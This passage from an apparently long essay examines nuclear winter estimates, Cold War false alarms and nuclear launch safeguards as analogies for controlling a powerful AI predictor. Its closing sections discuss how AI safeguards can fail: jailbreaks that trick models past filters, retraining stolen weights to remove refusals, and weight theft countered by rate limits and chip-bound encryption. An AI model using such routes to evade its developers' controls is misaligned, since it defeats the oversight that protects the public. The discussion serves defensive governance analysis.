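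Newer work has not resolved the dispute. Piacente (2026) reports in *Un conflicto nuclear en la frontera entre Ucrania y Rusia podría alterar* that University of Exeter researchers modelled a nuclear war on the border between Ukraine and Russia. They found that the northern hemisphere would cool by about 1 °C in the first year, with drops of up to 5 °C in Russia, and that the disturbance would last around six years. But their model started with 5 million tonnes of soot already in the stratosphere, so it does not test whether the soot would get there. Pugwash's *The Effects of a Nuclear War* (2026) collects papers from a June workshop in Stockholm on the science and politics of the subject. A United Nations scientific panel is due to report in 2027.

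### Why most analysts expect survivors

Killing everyone is much harder than killing most people. Even with 150 million tonnes of soot, no trade and no new sources of food, the 2022 models show enough food for about 1.4 billion people at the end of the second year. Australia does unusually well because it grows a lot of wheat, which holds up there in the simulations, and New Zealand also suffers less than most countries. Both would probably receive many refugees, and harvests would be at their worst in the third and fourth years, which the 1.4 billion figure doesn't cover. The number of survivors could therefore fall well below 1.4 billion, but it would still be far above zero.

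Participants in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, a 2022 forecasting exercise, gave similar reasons, which the Forecasting Research Institute summarises in *What do XPT forecasts tell us about nuclear risk*. They argued that a war between great powers would mostly hit the northern hemisphere, and that some people live in places nobody would target, such as the Arctic tundra and isolated Pacific islands.

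The argument that nuclear winter could cause human extinction relies mainly on what the models might be missing. TTAPS warned in 1983 that cold, darkness and radioactivity together could seriously threaten the survivors. CISAC's announcement of Toon's lecture compares the effects to those of the asteroid impact 66 million years ago, which wiped out about 75% of known species, and says that nearly everyone on Earth could die. But it also describes the asteroid's effects as more extreme. Humans can also store grain and fish from boats, which dinosaurs could not. Nobody can rule out extinction, but none of the published models produces it.

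The tournament tried to put numbers on both outcomes. Its 169 participants included superforecasters, people with an excellent record of predicting world events, and a small group of nuclear experts. They discussed the questions in teams and could revise their answers. These are the median forecasts for the period up to 2100:

| Group | More than 10% of humanity dies within five years | Extinction, or fewer than 5,000 survivors |
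|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters (88) | 4% | 0.074% |
| Nuclear experts (13) | 8% | 0.55% |

Dividing one column by the other gives a rough idea of how likely each group thought a catastrophe was to end in extinction. The result is about 1 in 54 for superforecasters and about 1 in 15 for the experts. These are ratios of medians, so they may not exactly match many individual forecasters' views. The Forecasting Research Institute suggests that the groups differed more about nuclear winter than about the chance of war. Neither figure deserves much confidence, because nobody can check a forecast of extinction against experience and there were only 13 experts.

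The philosopher Toby Ord estimated in his 2020 book *The Precipice* that nuclear war had a 0.1% chance of causing an existential catastrophe by 2120. His estimate includes a collapse from which humanity never recovers, which the tournament's question counts only if almost everyone dies. His figure should therefore be higher than an extinction forecast, but the nuclear experts' figure is more than five times as high as his, which suggests that these numbers are uncertain. Still, Ord and both groups put the risk below 1%.

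### How much harm the argument about AI needs

Nuclear weapons are strong evidence that a technology without goals can cause a global catastrophe. A large war could almost certainly kill hundreds of millions of people directly. Whether it would kill billions depends on the disputed link between fire and soot, but the possibility is serious enough that nobody could reasonably call the arsenals safe. The evidence that they could cause human extinction is weak, and estimates of that risk by people who have studied it differ by a factor of five or more.

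The general lesson for AI is that a technology without goals can still be catastrophic, and one that could kill a billion people is enough to show this, even if it couldn't cause extinction. Nuclear weapons don't establish the stronger claim that a scientific predictor could itself be an existential risk. Anyone who makes that claim has to show how people could use a predictor to kill everyone or to cause a permanent collapse, for example with an engineered disease.

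The famine research also suggests that an operator can cause far more harm than he intends. A leader who ordered an attack on another country's cities might starve people on other continents, and some of his own citizens, by disrupting the weather and the grain trade. *Today's AI Threat*, published in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, argues that AI resembles the slow and uncertain cascades of nuclear winter more than the suddenness of a nuclear attack. Governments had owned nuclear weapons for 38 years when TTAPS published their paper. An honest predictor might have warned them earlier, but only if someone had thought to ask it about the smoke from burning cities.

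## The false alarms of 1979 to 1995: how close operators came by mistake

An operator can start a nuclear war without wanting one. If a warning system wrongly reports an attack and a leader believes it, he may order what he takes to be retaliation. The United States and the Soviet Union both had such false alarms during the Cold War, and Russia had another after it ended. None of them led to a launch, but people who have studied them disagree about whether good management or luck prevented one.

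### How little time a warning gives

By 1980 the American warning system relied on two kinds of sensor. Satellites picked up the heat of a missile's engine soon after launch, and ground radars tracked the missile some minutes later (Hart and Goldwater, 1980, *Recent False Alerts from the Nation's Missile Attack Warning System*). Heat and radar echoes are different physical signals, so something that causes a false reading in one kind of sensor is unlikely to cause one in the other.

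A land-based missile took about 30 minutes to fly between the Soviet Union and the United States. A missile from a submarine near the coast could arrive much sooner. The National Security Archive's document collection *The 3 A.M. Phone Call* (2012) reports that one American system built to detect such launches gave only three to seven minutes of warning. Officers needed part of the warning time to check whether the attack was real. Robert Gates, later Secretary of Defense, wrote that the president would have had three to seven minutes to order retaliation.

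Launch on warning is a readiness to launch once an attack is detected, before any warhead has landed. Missiles in silos can't move, so a country that waits may lose them. But a leader who launches on warning has to act on sensor data alone, and nobody can call a missile back. Bruce Blair, an expert on nuclear command, argued that safeguards weakened in the late 1970s, when American war plans came to include an option to launch under attack. American officials have denied that this amounted to a policy. According to the defence website Warrior Maven, Robert Bell of the National Security Council said at a 1999 press conference that the United States had no launch-on-warning strategy. Blair and the officials could both be right, because a military can prepare an option without planning to rely on it.

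Command posts dealt with ambiguous signals through three levels of conference call. Duty officers first held a missile display conference. If the threat looked possible, they brought in senior commanders for a threat assessment conference. A missile attack conference would have added the president. Hart and Goldwater counted 3,703 routine display conferences between January 1979 and June 1980, and another 147 about signals that might have indicated a threat to North America. Four incidents led to threat assessment conferences, and none led to a missile attack conference, which nobody had ever called. One of the four involved real missiles, which Soviet submarines had fired as part of troop training.

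### November 1979: a test attack on live screens

On 9 November 1979, screens at the North American Aerospace Defense Command (NORAD) in Colorado showed a mass Soviet missile attack, including more than 200 missiles from submarines. NORAD's staff could not immediately tell that the warning was false, and they began the alert procedures. Defense Secretary Harold Brown explained in a memo to President Carter that a simulated attack, meant for testing, had got into the live warning display. In *NORAD False Alarm* (1979), White House aide William Odom recommended passing the memo on to the president.

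Other command posts received data directly from some of the sensors. Within a minute, officers at the Pentagon and at Strategic Air Command (SAC), which ran the bombers and land-based missiles, noticed that the satellites and radars were working normally and had detected no launches. A threat assessment conference judged the attack false less than six minutes after the first alarm. By then, ten fighters had taken off, as had the aircraft from which a president would command a nuclear war, though the president was not on board.

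In the 1979 false alarm, test software was running on NORAD's computers, and its output moved to the live display for reasons that nobody fully explained. The National Security Archive therefore calls the usual story, that somebody loaded the wrong training tape, a distortion. NORAD's commander later admitted that his staff could not reproduce the exact failure.

The Union of Concerned Scientists, an advocacy group, writes that missile crews went on the highest alert and bomber crews boarded their planes, but Brown wrote in his memo that no nuclear forces went on increased alert. Brown had an obvious interest in reassuring the president, though, and may have made the response sound more orderly than it was. A later collection from the National Security Archive reports that NORAD concluded after eight minutes that an attack was under way, which is hard to reconcile with everyone having dismissed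 the threat in under six.

The most famous part of the story, the calls to Carter's national security adviser, Zbigniew Brzezinski, may belong to a different night. According to Gates, Brzezinski got a call at three in the morning reporting 250 Soviet missiles, then another reporting 2,200. He was a minute away from phoning the president when he learned in a third call that other warning systems showed nothing. Gates links this to the exercise tapes, and the Archive's 2012 account dates it to 9 November 1979. But Podvig (2023), in *Nuclear weapons, AI, and the June 1980 US false alarms*, connects the calls to the alarm of 3 June 1980, which began at about 2:25 a.m. in Washington.

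### June 1980: a faulty chip

NORAD constantly sent messages to the other command posts to check that the lines worked. These messages had the same format as a real attack warning, with zeros where the number of missiles would go. In 1980 a chip that cost 46 cents began to replace some of the zeros with twos. Podvig pieced together the events of 3 June from official accounts that do not always agree:

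| Time | What the displays showed | What people did |
|---|---|---|
| 2:25 | At SAC, 2 submarine-launched missiles, then 200 | SAC phoned NORAD, which had no sign of any launch |
| 2:27 | | SAC ordered bomber and tanker crews to start their engines |
| 2:28–2:29 | SAC's display cleared | NORAD gave the all-clear, and crews shut down their engines but stayed on board |
| 2:31 | At SAC, 2,020 land-based missiles | |
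| 2:37 | At the Pentagon, 200 submarine-launched missiles | |
| 2:39 | At the Pentagon, soon afterwards, 220 land-based missiles that had already landed | The Pentagon called a missile display conference |
| 2:49 | | The Pentagon raised it to a threat assessment conference |
| 2:51 | | The Pacific Command's airborne command post took off |
| 2:54 | | NORAD formally confirmed that there was no attack |
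| 2:57–2:58 | | The conference ended, and then SAC's alert |

Officers told Senate investigators that they had recognised the data as false within minutes. The sensors showed nothing, the numbers followed no plausible pattern, and the attack data differed between command posts. It still took them 33 minutes to end the alert. Hart and Goldwater accept that the duty officer called the threat assessment conference to make sure everyone knew there was no danger. Podvig finds this far too generous, and the record supports him, because the conference caused a command aircraft to take off.

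NORAD then ran its computers in the same configuration to reproduce the fault, which recurred on 6 June. SAC's crews started their engines again, three days after learning that the system was sending false messages.

Afterwards NORAD changed the test message so that it no longer looked like a warning. It also installed a display of its outgoing messages, because its staff had been unable to see what they were sending to the other posts. SAC told its duty officers that, under most conditions, they should compare NORAD's warnings with the direct sensor data before sending crews to their aircraft.

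Hart and Goldwater concluded that the United States had not been close to nuclear war, since starting engines is many steps away from an attack. This seems right for June 1980, but nobody could promise that the problem was solved. Brown told Carter that NORAD could not make the suspect chip fail again in tests, and Podvig points out that twos appearing at random do not explain a display of 9,000 missiles during a brief earlier incident on 28 May.

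### Two alarms in Moscow

*False alarm, nuclear danger* (Forden, Podvig and Postol, 2000) recounts that Lieutenant Colonel Stanislav Petrov commanded a Soviet early-warning bunker shortly after midnight on 26 September 1983. Documents published by the National Security Archive (2018) show that senior Soviet officials that year feared, to varying degrees, a Western first strike under cover of a NATO exercise.

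Sunlight reflected off clouds caused Petrov's satellites to report that the United States had launched five missiles. Petrov was a software engineer who worked on the warning system, and he knew its weaknesses better than most officers would have. The system had entered service in late 1982 before it was fully ready, according to Russia Matters' *Nuclear Near Miss* (2018). Petrov also doubted that anyone would begin a nuclear war with five missiles. He phoned his superiors and told them the alarm was false.

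*The Algorithm and the Bomb*, by Nazir and Imtiaz, probably exaggerates in calling a retaliatory strike "almost certain" had Petrov confirmed the attack. At least three levels of command stood between him and any decision to act, and the computer sent serious alarms up the chain automatically. Soviet forces were also organised mainly to absorb an attack and strike back afterwards. A warning could lead the General Staff to issue a preliminary command that prepared the forces, but a launch would probably have had to wait for nuclear explosions on Soviet soil. Blair, however, thought that leaders with a couple of minutes to decide would have retaliated. Petrov could not know how they would react, and he deserves credit for contradicting a computer that the system's designers trusted more than they trusted its operators.

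On 25 January 1995, Norwegian and American scientists launched a large research rocket from northern Norway to study the northern lights. Norway had notified Russia in advance, but the notice did not reach the radar crews. On their screens, the rocket looked like a missile from an American submarine. The alarm reached President Boris Yeltsin, who said the next day that he had used his nuclear briefcase, a portable link to the military command, for the first time. Within minutes, the Russians could see that the rocket was flying away from their territory.

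The popular story that Yeltsin was minutes away from ordering an attack rests on much thinner public evidence than we have about the American alarms. He also had little reason to expect an attack, because relations between Moscow and Washington were fairly good. Still, the alarm did reach a head of state. The radar had correctly detected a real rocket, but the information that would have explained it was in another office.

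### How far the risk is human

The false alarms only partly support the common description of nuclear risk as entirely human. Only people could order a launch, and the machines had no goals of their own. But a faulty chip, a test program and sunlight on clouds created dangers that no operator had intended. In June 1980, SAC's procedures added to the danger, because SAC assumed that an attack could come at any moment and had told its officers to act on the first sign of one.

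One side's precautions can also alarm the other. After the 1979 alarm became public, the Soviet leader Leonid Brezhnev wrote to Carter that it had been "fraught with a tremendous danger". Journalists asked the Pentagon whether Soviet officers might detect an American alert and start their own. An official replied that he hoped the Soviet safeguards were as good as the American ones.

In the 1980s the Soviet Union gave machines a larger role through a system called Perimeter, because its leaders feared that an American strike would kill them before they could order retaliation. According to the National Security Archive, Perimeter could act under specified conditions, such as nuclear explosions combined with a loss of contact with the leadership. A few officers in a deep bunker could then launch rockets that transmitted firing orders to the missiles in their silos. Blair was uneasy that the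 system relied on so much automation and so few people. But Perimeter could also have made a war by mistake less likely, since leaders who are sure of retaliation have less reason to launch on an uncertain warning. The system also had no goals of its own, and people had chosen the conditions in advance.

Most of the current debate is about AI. AI Frontiers' *AI Will Not Start a Nuclear War, but Humans Might* (2026) argues that no leader will hand over the most important decision of his life to a machine. An American law from the 2025 defence budget calls for keeping a human in the loop, and in 2024 Joe Biden and Xi Jinping agreed that AI should never have the authority to launch. A study of more than 9,000 AI-related procurement requests from the Chinese military found none for nuclear decisions. The article predicts that AI will instead raise the risk of war through its effects on people,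 by way of arms races, deception and faster weapons. Hypersonic glide missiles can avoid detection until late in flight, which could leave leaders less than ten minutes to decide, rather than 15 to 30.

People therefore remain the likelier cause of a nuclear war, but it matters what they see before they decide. Nazir and Imtiaz note that the agreement between Biden and Xi covers the launch decision but not the AI that may process information beforehand. According to the Arms Control Association, governments also have no agreed definition of a "human in the loop". Podvig doubts that human presence guarantees much. In 1980, officers took a display of random numbers seriously even though they could look at the sensor data. He suspects that a polished assessment from an AI would be harder to dismiss, particularly if nobody at NORAD could explain how the AI had produced it.

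### Luck or good management

Brown thought the 1979 alarm was reassuring on the whole, because people compared warning information from several independent routes and the system corrected its errors before they could spread. Hart and Goldwater reached a similar verdict on June 1980, finding that people had noticed when the machines failed.

In his 1984 book *Normal Accidents*, the sociologist Charles Perrow argued that serious accidents are inevitable in systems where many parts interact in ways nobody can fully foresee and one failure quickly leads to the next. Better parts help, but designers can't test every combination of failures, and a new safety device adds more combinations. NORAD's test message, for example, was meant to make communications more reliable, but it became the source of the false attack warning.

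The political scientist Scott Sagan applied this thinking to nuclear weapons. He argues that the same false alarms could have gone much worse if they had coincided with a Soviet missile test or a political crisis that had already put officers on edge. He also thinks that military organisations learn too little from their mistakes because they blame a cheap chip or a careless individual rather than the design of the command system. Events after Brown's 1979 memo fit this view. Brown told Carter that new rules had eliminated the possibility of a repeat, but seven months later a different fault sent bomber crews to their planes. In 1985 the GAO, the US government's audit office, found that false events were still happening.

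Redundancy did much to resolve the American alarms of 1979 and 1980. The errors entered the warning system downstream of the sensors, so checking the sensors could expose them. In Petrov's case the satellites themselves were wrong, and he relied on his knowledge of the system and a guess about how the Americans would attack. The 1995 alarm ended once radar had tracked the rocket for long enough to show that it was not a threat. These safeguards all require a few spare minutes and someone willing to believe that the machine is wrong, and both are harder to find in a crisis. None of the four alarms occurred during a direct military confrontation, so they are weak evidence about how the safeguards would perform in one.

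### Eighty-one years without nuclear use

Nobody has used a nuclear weapon in war since August 1945, and a simple calculation shows how much this record can tell us. Suppose that the chance of use is the same every year, p, and that each year is independent of the others. The chance of 81 years without use is then (1 − p)^81. Solving

(1 − p)^81 = 0.05

gives p ≈ 3.6%. If the annual risk had been higher than that, a record this quiet would have had less than a 5% chance of happening.

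| Annual risk | Chance of 81 years without use | Chance of a century without use |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 92% | 90% |
| 1% | 44% | 37% |
| 2% | 19% | 13% |
| 3.6% | 5% | 3% |

The record makes an annual risk well above 3.6% implausible, but it isn't enough to tell smaller risks apart. It is quite consistent with a risk of 1% a year, and at that rate nuclear weapons would more likely than not be used within a century.

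The risk has not been constant. It was presumably much higher in October 1962, when American ships hunted a Soviet submarine carrying a nuclear torpedo, than in most months since. The 3.6% figure is still an upper limit on the average risk over the 81 years, but we can infer little from it about any particular year. The years are not really independent either, since the same rivalries, leaders and warning systems last for decades. A flaw that only a severe crisis would expose could have persisted through all 81 years.

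Survivorship bias is another problem. Anyone alive to do the calculation will find a record without a nuclear war that killed everyone, however risky their history was. This matters less for nuclear war than for extinction, because most analysts expect survivors even after a very large war, and nearly everyone would survive the use of a single bomb. The survivors could observe that the record had ended.

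Researchers have tried to estimate the risk better by looking at its causes or asking experts. Barrett, Baum and Hostetler (2013) modelled how often false alarms occur and how likely a leader is to launch because of one. Their central estimates for an accidental war between the United States and Russia were about 1 to 2% a year, with very wide uncertainty. In a 2024 survey by the Forecasting Research Institute, the median expert gave a 5% chance that nuclear weapons would kill more than 10 million people by 2045, and the median superforecaster gave 1%. Spread evenly over 21 years, these probabilities are about 0.24% and 0.05% a year.

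The survey covers deliberate as well as accidental wars between any countries, so its figures should be higher than those for one kind of accident, but they are several times lower. At least one of the two central estimates must be badly wrong, unless accidental wars usually kill fewer than 10 million people. The model depends heavily on the chance that a leader would launch because of a false alarm, and no leader ever has, so there is little data to settle the matter.

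### What an honest predictor would change

A scientific predictor would probably have helped in 1979 and 1980. Because the satellites and radars showed no attack, it should have immediately put the chance of a real one near zero, and an officer might then have kept the crews out of their planes. In 1995, it could also have connected Norway's launch notice to the radar track, if someone had given it the notice.

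Harder cases would remain. Nazir and Imtiaz imagine an official who learns from an AI that a launch is 94% probable. Even if that probability is calibrated, meaning that events given a 94% chance happen 94% of the time, about one such warning in 17 would be false. A frightened leader could easily treat 94% as certainty. Another might hear 5% and decide he can't risk waiting.

Engineers also couldn't check the predictor's high probabilities against experience, because warning systems have recorded thousands of harmless events but no nuclear attacks. They would have to use simulations to test whether events the predictor rated at 94% turned out to be attacks 94% of the time.

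Nazir and Imtiaz favour designs that slow the process down when the data look strange. An honest predictor suits this approach because it would report its uncertainty. But a country can safely wait only if its forces can survive an attack, and a government that relies on launch on warning has given up much of the time in which it could use a careful answer.

On 3 October 1979, a radar on the West Coast reported a missile from a submarine, which turned out to be part of an old rocket falling out of orbit. In *SIOP Changes and Tactical Warning* (1979), Odom, Brzezinski's military assistant, recalls listening on the phone as NORAD repeated "we have high confidence in the system", and wondering how to use the four or five minutes that were left. The duty officer at the Pentagon considered bringing in Brzezinski and Brown, but decided against it because no second radar had confirmed the track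 and the predicted time of impact was passing.

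## Launch authority and weapon locks: who can give the order

None of the duty officers who handled the false alarms had the authority to order a nuclear strike. In the United States only the president can give that order, and over eight decades the government has developed locks, codes and rules to keep everyone else from launching a weapon. These safeguards work well against thieves, impostors and rogue officers, but do very little to stop a leader who gives a terrible order.

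### Always and never

A nuclear-armed state wants its weapons to launch every time its leader orders it and never at any other time. Specialists call this the always/never dilemma. Arceneaux (2023), in *Nuclear Command and Control and Strategic Stability*, argues that the steps a state takes to keep its forces ready for a crisis weaken its barriers against unwanted use. A lock, for example, is only useful if few people have the code, but an attack that kills those people could leave the weapons unusable. Giving the code to more officers solves that problem but increases the number of people who could start a war.

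Most of the public evidence comes from the United States, which keeps much secret but has released many documents on the subject (Wellerstein, 2020). *All the King's Weapons* (Knight-Boyle, 2025) describes how American policy moved back and forth between the two requirements. In 1948 President Truman refused to let the military keep the bombs. They had no locks, so anyone who held one could set it off, and Truman did not want "some dashing lieutenant colonel" to decide when to drop one.

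President Eisenhower worried that a surprise attack would leave commanders unable to reach him. In 1956 he gave air defence forces advance permission to use nuclear weapons against bombers attacking the United States. In 1959 he let certain commanders respond to a major attack if they had no time or means to contact the president. Standing orders from the same period called for a full nuclear response against both the Soviet Union and China if the president died or disappeared during an attack. President Johnson revised those orders in 1968, after the advisers he met with unanimously recommended it.

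Arceneaux argues that letting lower-level commanders use nuclear weapons early in a crisis makes unintended escalation more likely, even if neither side has crossed a line the other had drawn. The United States gradually took this authority back from its commanders, and the last formal delegation appears to have ended in 1992. Robert Kehler, a former head of Strategic Command, which now runs American nuclear forces, told Knight-Boyle that officials had come to see that the risks outweighed the benefits. Better warning systems and communications also helped, because a president who can reach his forces within minutes has less need to delegate.

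A simple calculation shows how safety and readiness conflict. Suppose each launch officer has a 1 in 1,000 chance of trying to launch without orders and a 1 in 100 chance of failing to act on a real order. These numbers are invented, and the table also assumes that officers decide independently.

| Who has to act | Chance of a launch without orders | Chance of no launch when ordered |
|---|---|---|
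| One officer | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 100 |
| Two officers together | 1 in 1,000,000 | about 1 in 50 |
| Any two of five two-officer crews | 1 in 100 billion | less than 1 in a million |

Requiring two officers makes an unauthorised launch a thousand times less likely but doubles the chance that a real order fails. The last row resembles the arrangement for American land-based missiles. According to Knight-Boyle, five crews of two officers control each squadron of 50 missiles, and the missiles launch if any two crews turn their keys. Compared with a single officer, this arrangement reduces both the chance of an unauthorised launch and the chance that a real order fails, so good design can make the dilemma less severe. But officers don't decide independently when a valid order reaches all five crews at once. The launch could also go ahead even if six of the ten officers refused.

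### What each safeguard prevents

A permissive action link (PAL) is a coded lock that interrupts a nuclear weapon's arming circuits until someone enters a code held by a higher command. A thief, an ally or a rebellious unit that seized a locked bomb would not be able to use it. In June 1962 President Kennedy ordered PALs for American nuclear weapons in Europe, where allied pilots sat ready in planes carrying American bombs, with only a few American guards nearby. Engineers built later PALs deep into the weapon, and some disable it after several wrong codes.

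The two-person rule protects against a lone insider. Nobody may work on a nuclear weapon or launch one alone, and each person has to know enough about the task to notice if the other does something wrong. Missile crews turn their keys at the same time. On a submarine, a launch reportedly requires the captain and three other officers. The rule doesn't help if the two people agree to break it, or if both believe the same false information.

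Authentication codes protect against forged orders. According to Knight-Boyle, the president has a plastic card, nicknamed the biscuit, with a code that the National Security Agency generates daily. The president reads this code to the command centre to confirm his identity. The centre then sends the crews an encrypted message of about 150 characters, which includes codes to unlock the missiles. The crews compare the message's authentication codes with those on a sealed card in their safe. Losing the biscuit mainly threatens the ability to launch when the president orders it. Bill Clinton reportedly lost his for months, and the FBI recovered Ronald Reagan's from a hospital bin after he was shot in 1981.

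Accidents need a different safeguard, because a fire or a crash could set off a weapon without anyone entering a code. Environmental sensing switches keep a weapon from arming until they detect the conditions of a real attack, such as the acceleration of a missile launch or the change in air pressure during a long fall. A bomb that rolls off a truck should therefore stay unarmed.

On 24 January 1961, a B-52 bomber broke up over Goldsboro, North Carolina, with two hydrogen bombs on board. The break-up pulled out the rods that start a bomb's arming sequence, and one of the bombs fell much as it would have in an attack. Its timers ran, its pressure switches closed and its parachute opened. It didn't explode because a switch was still set to "safe", and only the crew could change it from the cockpit. In a 1969 memo, Parker Jones, a safety engineer at Sandia National Laboratories, concluded that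 this one low-voltage switch had prevented a catastrophe. Sensors can't detect intent directly, and the Goldsboro accident produced nearly the same conditions as an attack. Later American weapons also require a particular pattern of electrical pulses that an accident is very unlikely to produce.

### Operators who preferred readiness

A safeguard works only if the people who operate it want it to. Bruce Blair, a Minuteman launch officer in the early 1970s, wrote in 2004 that Strategic Air Command had set the unlock codes for its Minuteman missiles to eight zeros. He said that commanders worried the locks might delay a wartime launch, and that the codes stayed at zero until 1977. The Air Force later told Congress that no one had ever used a code of eight zeros to enable a Minuteman, but Blair stood by his account. If he was right, civilian leaders were satisfied with locks that the military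 had made useless.

Britain openly chose not to put coded locks on its submarines, so its Trident crews can physically launch their missiles without a code from London. Usually only one British missile submarine is on patrol, and a surprise attack on London could kill everybody able to send it a code. The prime minister therefore writes sealed letters that tell the captains what to do if the government no longer exists. The navy relies on its officers' discipline and on procedures that no one can complete alone. American submarines had a similar arrangement for decades. Knight-Boyle notes that until the Pentagon finished fitting coded control devices in 1997, crews who had lost contact with their leaders could technically still launch.

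No British or American crew has launched a nuclear missile without orders, so there is no evidence in the record that discipline works worse than locks. The argument for locks is that they still work in the rare cases when discipline fails. A state that relies on its crews can select, train and watch them for years, which is much easier with a few hundred sailors than with millions of strangers.

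### A valid order from a reckless leader

None of these safeguards tests whether an order is wise. Sole authority, the American policy that the president alone can order the use of nuclear weapons, began as a restraint. On 10 August 1945, the day after the bombing of Nagasaki, the army's chief of staff wrote that nobody was to use another bomb on Japan without the president's express authority. Truman had told his cabinet that he could not bear the thought of killing another 100,000 people. Officials now defend the policy mostly by arguing that one person, without having to consult anyone, can decide within the few minutes a warning allows. Land-based missiles could leave their silos two minutes after the crews receive the order.

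In 1973 Major Harold Hering, an Air Force officer training to launch Minuteman missiles, asked how he could know that an order came from a sane president. The Air Force removed him from the course and later discharged him, on the grounds that a launch officer did not need to know this. His question still has no good answer. Launch officers can tell from the codes who sent an order. But Knight-Boyle explains that officers in an underground bunker get almost no information about why the president gave it, so they can't judge whether it is legal and have to presume that it is.

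President Nixon's last year in office raised similar doubts. DGI's *How to Limit Presidential Authority to Order the Use of Nuclear Weapons*, published at the University of Maryland, reports that Nixon was drinking heavily in 1974 and told reporters that one phone call from his office could kill 70 million people within 25 minutes. His defence secretary, James Schlesinger, reportedly told the military to check with him or with Henry Kissinger, the secretary of state, before acting on an emergency order from the president. Schlesinger had no legal power to demand this, and officers would have had no duty to obey him over the president. General Mark Milley, the country's top military officer, had no more authority than Schlesinger when he asked officers in the nuclear chain in January 2021 to call him if President Trump gave a launch order.

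Kehler and Greg Weaver, a former nuclear planner for the Joint Chiefs of Staff, think these fears are exaggerated in peacetime. Kehler told Knight-Boyle that if a president unexpectedly asked for a nuclear strike, senior officers would ask why, bring in advisers and refuse an illegal order. With no missiles incoming, they would have time. Weaver worries more about a president who behaves erratically during a war. A strike that kills 7 million Russian civilians could be legal, he says, if it would demonstrably save 170 million Americans. The legal case for a strike is therefore easier to make in a crisis, when officers also have the least time to examine it.

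The record of past presidents is somewhat reassuring. CSIS's *A Sobering Duty*, a study of each president's experience with the system, finds that most were horrified by the plans for total nuclear war, and that those who made nuclear threats still tried to avoid using the weapons. But this record covers fewer than fifteen people, and safeguards are meant to protect against a president who acts differently.

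Congress has considered alternatives to the president's sole authority since Nixon resigned. The Congressional Research Service's *Authority to order the use of nuclear weapons* (1975) described for a House subcommittee how five nuclear states made the decision. A current bill, H.R. 669, would forbid a president to use nuclear weapons first unless Congress had declared war and expressly authorised the strike. It would still let the president alone order retaliation, so a president who believed a false warning could strike first while thinking he was retaliating. In 2017, the scholars Richard Betts and Matthew Waxman proposed a smaller change, under which the defence secretary would confirm that an order to strike first was genuine and the attorney general would confirm that it was legal.

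Opponents argue that such rules could weaken deterrence, because an enemy might doubt that the president could act in time. This is a serious objection to requiring a second signature for retaliation, but a much weaker one for first use, where the president usually chooses the timing. Allies who count on an American threat to use nuclear weapons first might disagree, since requiring a vote in Congress could make that threat less believable.

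### Locks on answers

Authorised use of nuclear weapons is extremely rare, so their locks can stay closed nearly all the time. A scientific predictor would provide most of its value by answering questions all day, so its owner couldn't just keep it locked and would have to decide who may ask which questions.

AI companies have begun to do this through tiered access, which gives trusted users functions that the public can't use. Axios reported in September 2026 that OpenAI would restrict the full cyber capabilities of its GPT-6 Astra model to a small group of testers. Anthropic first shared its Mythos 5 model only with selected organisations so they could fix weaknesses in their software, as Gibbons (2026) describes in *The Manhattan Project Mindset*.

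Tiered access to a predictor could work the same way. A registered vaccine laboratory might get answers about dangerous viruses while an anonymous user would not. Like a PAL, this would prevent some misuse by strangers who can reach the technology but have no permission to use it. It would not stop a researcher at the laboratory who wanted to cause an outbreak, because he would have permission.

Tiers are also easier to get around than a PAL. The Federation of American Scientists' *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Risks* (2026), which summarises a meeting of more than 60 specialists, notes that a wide variety of people could jailbreak AI systems, meaning trick them into ignoring their safeguards. A filter on questions resembles an environmental sensing switch more than a coded lock, because it has to infer a harmful purpose from circumstances. At Goldsboro, an accident produced nearly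 the right circumstances for arming a bomb. Someone who wants a dangerous answer can deliberately make the circumstances look innocent, and can try again when a question fails.

Withdrawing access also doesn't take back the answers a user already has from the predictor. An officer who knows only a weapon's old code can't arm it after the army changes the code, but a correct method for making a pathogen more contagious would work just as well a year after the company closed the user's account. The user could also pass it on to people who never had an account. The company would still deny him help with new problems, which matters if a project takes many months and keeps running into difficulties.

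### Two people for the irreversible steps

In *Nuclear Weapons Policy Taught Us How to Control Existential Technology*, Maness (2026) proposes dual control for AI actions that could cause irreversible harm. He knows the two-person rule from his time as a nuclear command officer. A company could apply the rule to a few rare, dangerous decisions, such as switching off the filter, copying the weights or giving a customer access to the highest tier. Applying it to every question would make a predictor nearly useless, but for these decisions it would add little work and would stop a single bribed or angry employee.

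Reviewing answers would be much harder. A launch officer checks whether two codes match, but a reviewer would have to judge what a stranger will do with information about a protein, and might need to be as expert as the person asking. In the earlier example of the lake, the manager who wanted more trout and the developer who wanted fewer asked the same questions, so a second person reading those questions would have approved both. The reviewer would need to know who was asking and what they planned to do, which is closer to how a laboratory licenses its staff than to how a crew launches a missile.

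A second approver also adds little protection if they aren't independent of the first. Two employees of the same company who would both profit from a release are less likely to disagree than one employee and one government inspector. A missile squadron has the same weakness, because its officers all have the same training and trust the same chain of command.

### Guarding the weights

These restrictions don't constrain anyone who has copied the weights, so companies have to protect the weights about as carefully as an army protects its warheads. *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), a report by the research organisation RAND, sets out five security levels, the highest of which should stop most attacks by the most capable states. RAND did not think any company could reach that level at the time.

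Some protections barely affect users. In May 2025 Anthropic announced that it had limited how fast data could leave the systems that held its weights. If the weights took up one terabyte and the outgoing connection allowed one megabyte per second, a thief would need more than eleven days to copy them, and the company might detect the theft in that time. Ordinary answers are so short that users would hardly notice the limit. This eases the always/never dilemma much as voting crews do, although it doesn't stop someone from carrying out a hard drive.

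Someone who steals a copy of a predictor can use it, because they can leave out the filter. A stolen warhead with a modern PAL stays locked, because the lock is part of the weapon and is very hard to remove without ruining it. Developers can also train a model to refuse dangerous questions, but somebody with the weights can train it further until it stops refusing. Maness himself acknowledges that "weights can be copied", which makes dual control much less useful once a copy is outside the company. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025), a review of 43 works, reports that releasing trained weights creates a risk of spread with no direct nuclear parallel.

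A PAL for AI would need to attach the lock to something that people can't copy. One way would be to encrypt the weights so that only certain chips could decrypt them, and to make those chips stop working unless the owner renewed their permission. A thief with only the encrypted file couldn't run the model, and the owner could shut off the chips by letting their permission expire. But if someone extracted the unencrypted weights, that copy and every copy made from it would be unlocked, whereas defeating the lock on one nuclear warhead leaves the others locked.

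Hatz mentions proposals for "Permissive Action Links for AI" in connection with Jeffrey Ding's 2024 study of American cooperation on nuclear safety with the Soviet Union, Russia and China. Ding found that states could share complex safety technology only with close technical cooperation and a lot of trust, since each side risked exposing secrets about its own weapons. An American company that offered such a lock to a Chinese one would face the same problem. Because the lock is designed to let somebody switch off a model, the Chinese company might suspect that it contained a hidden way to switch off its own models.

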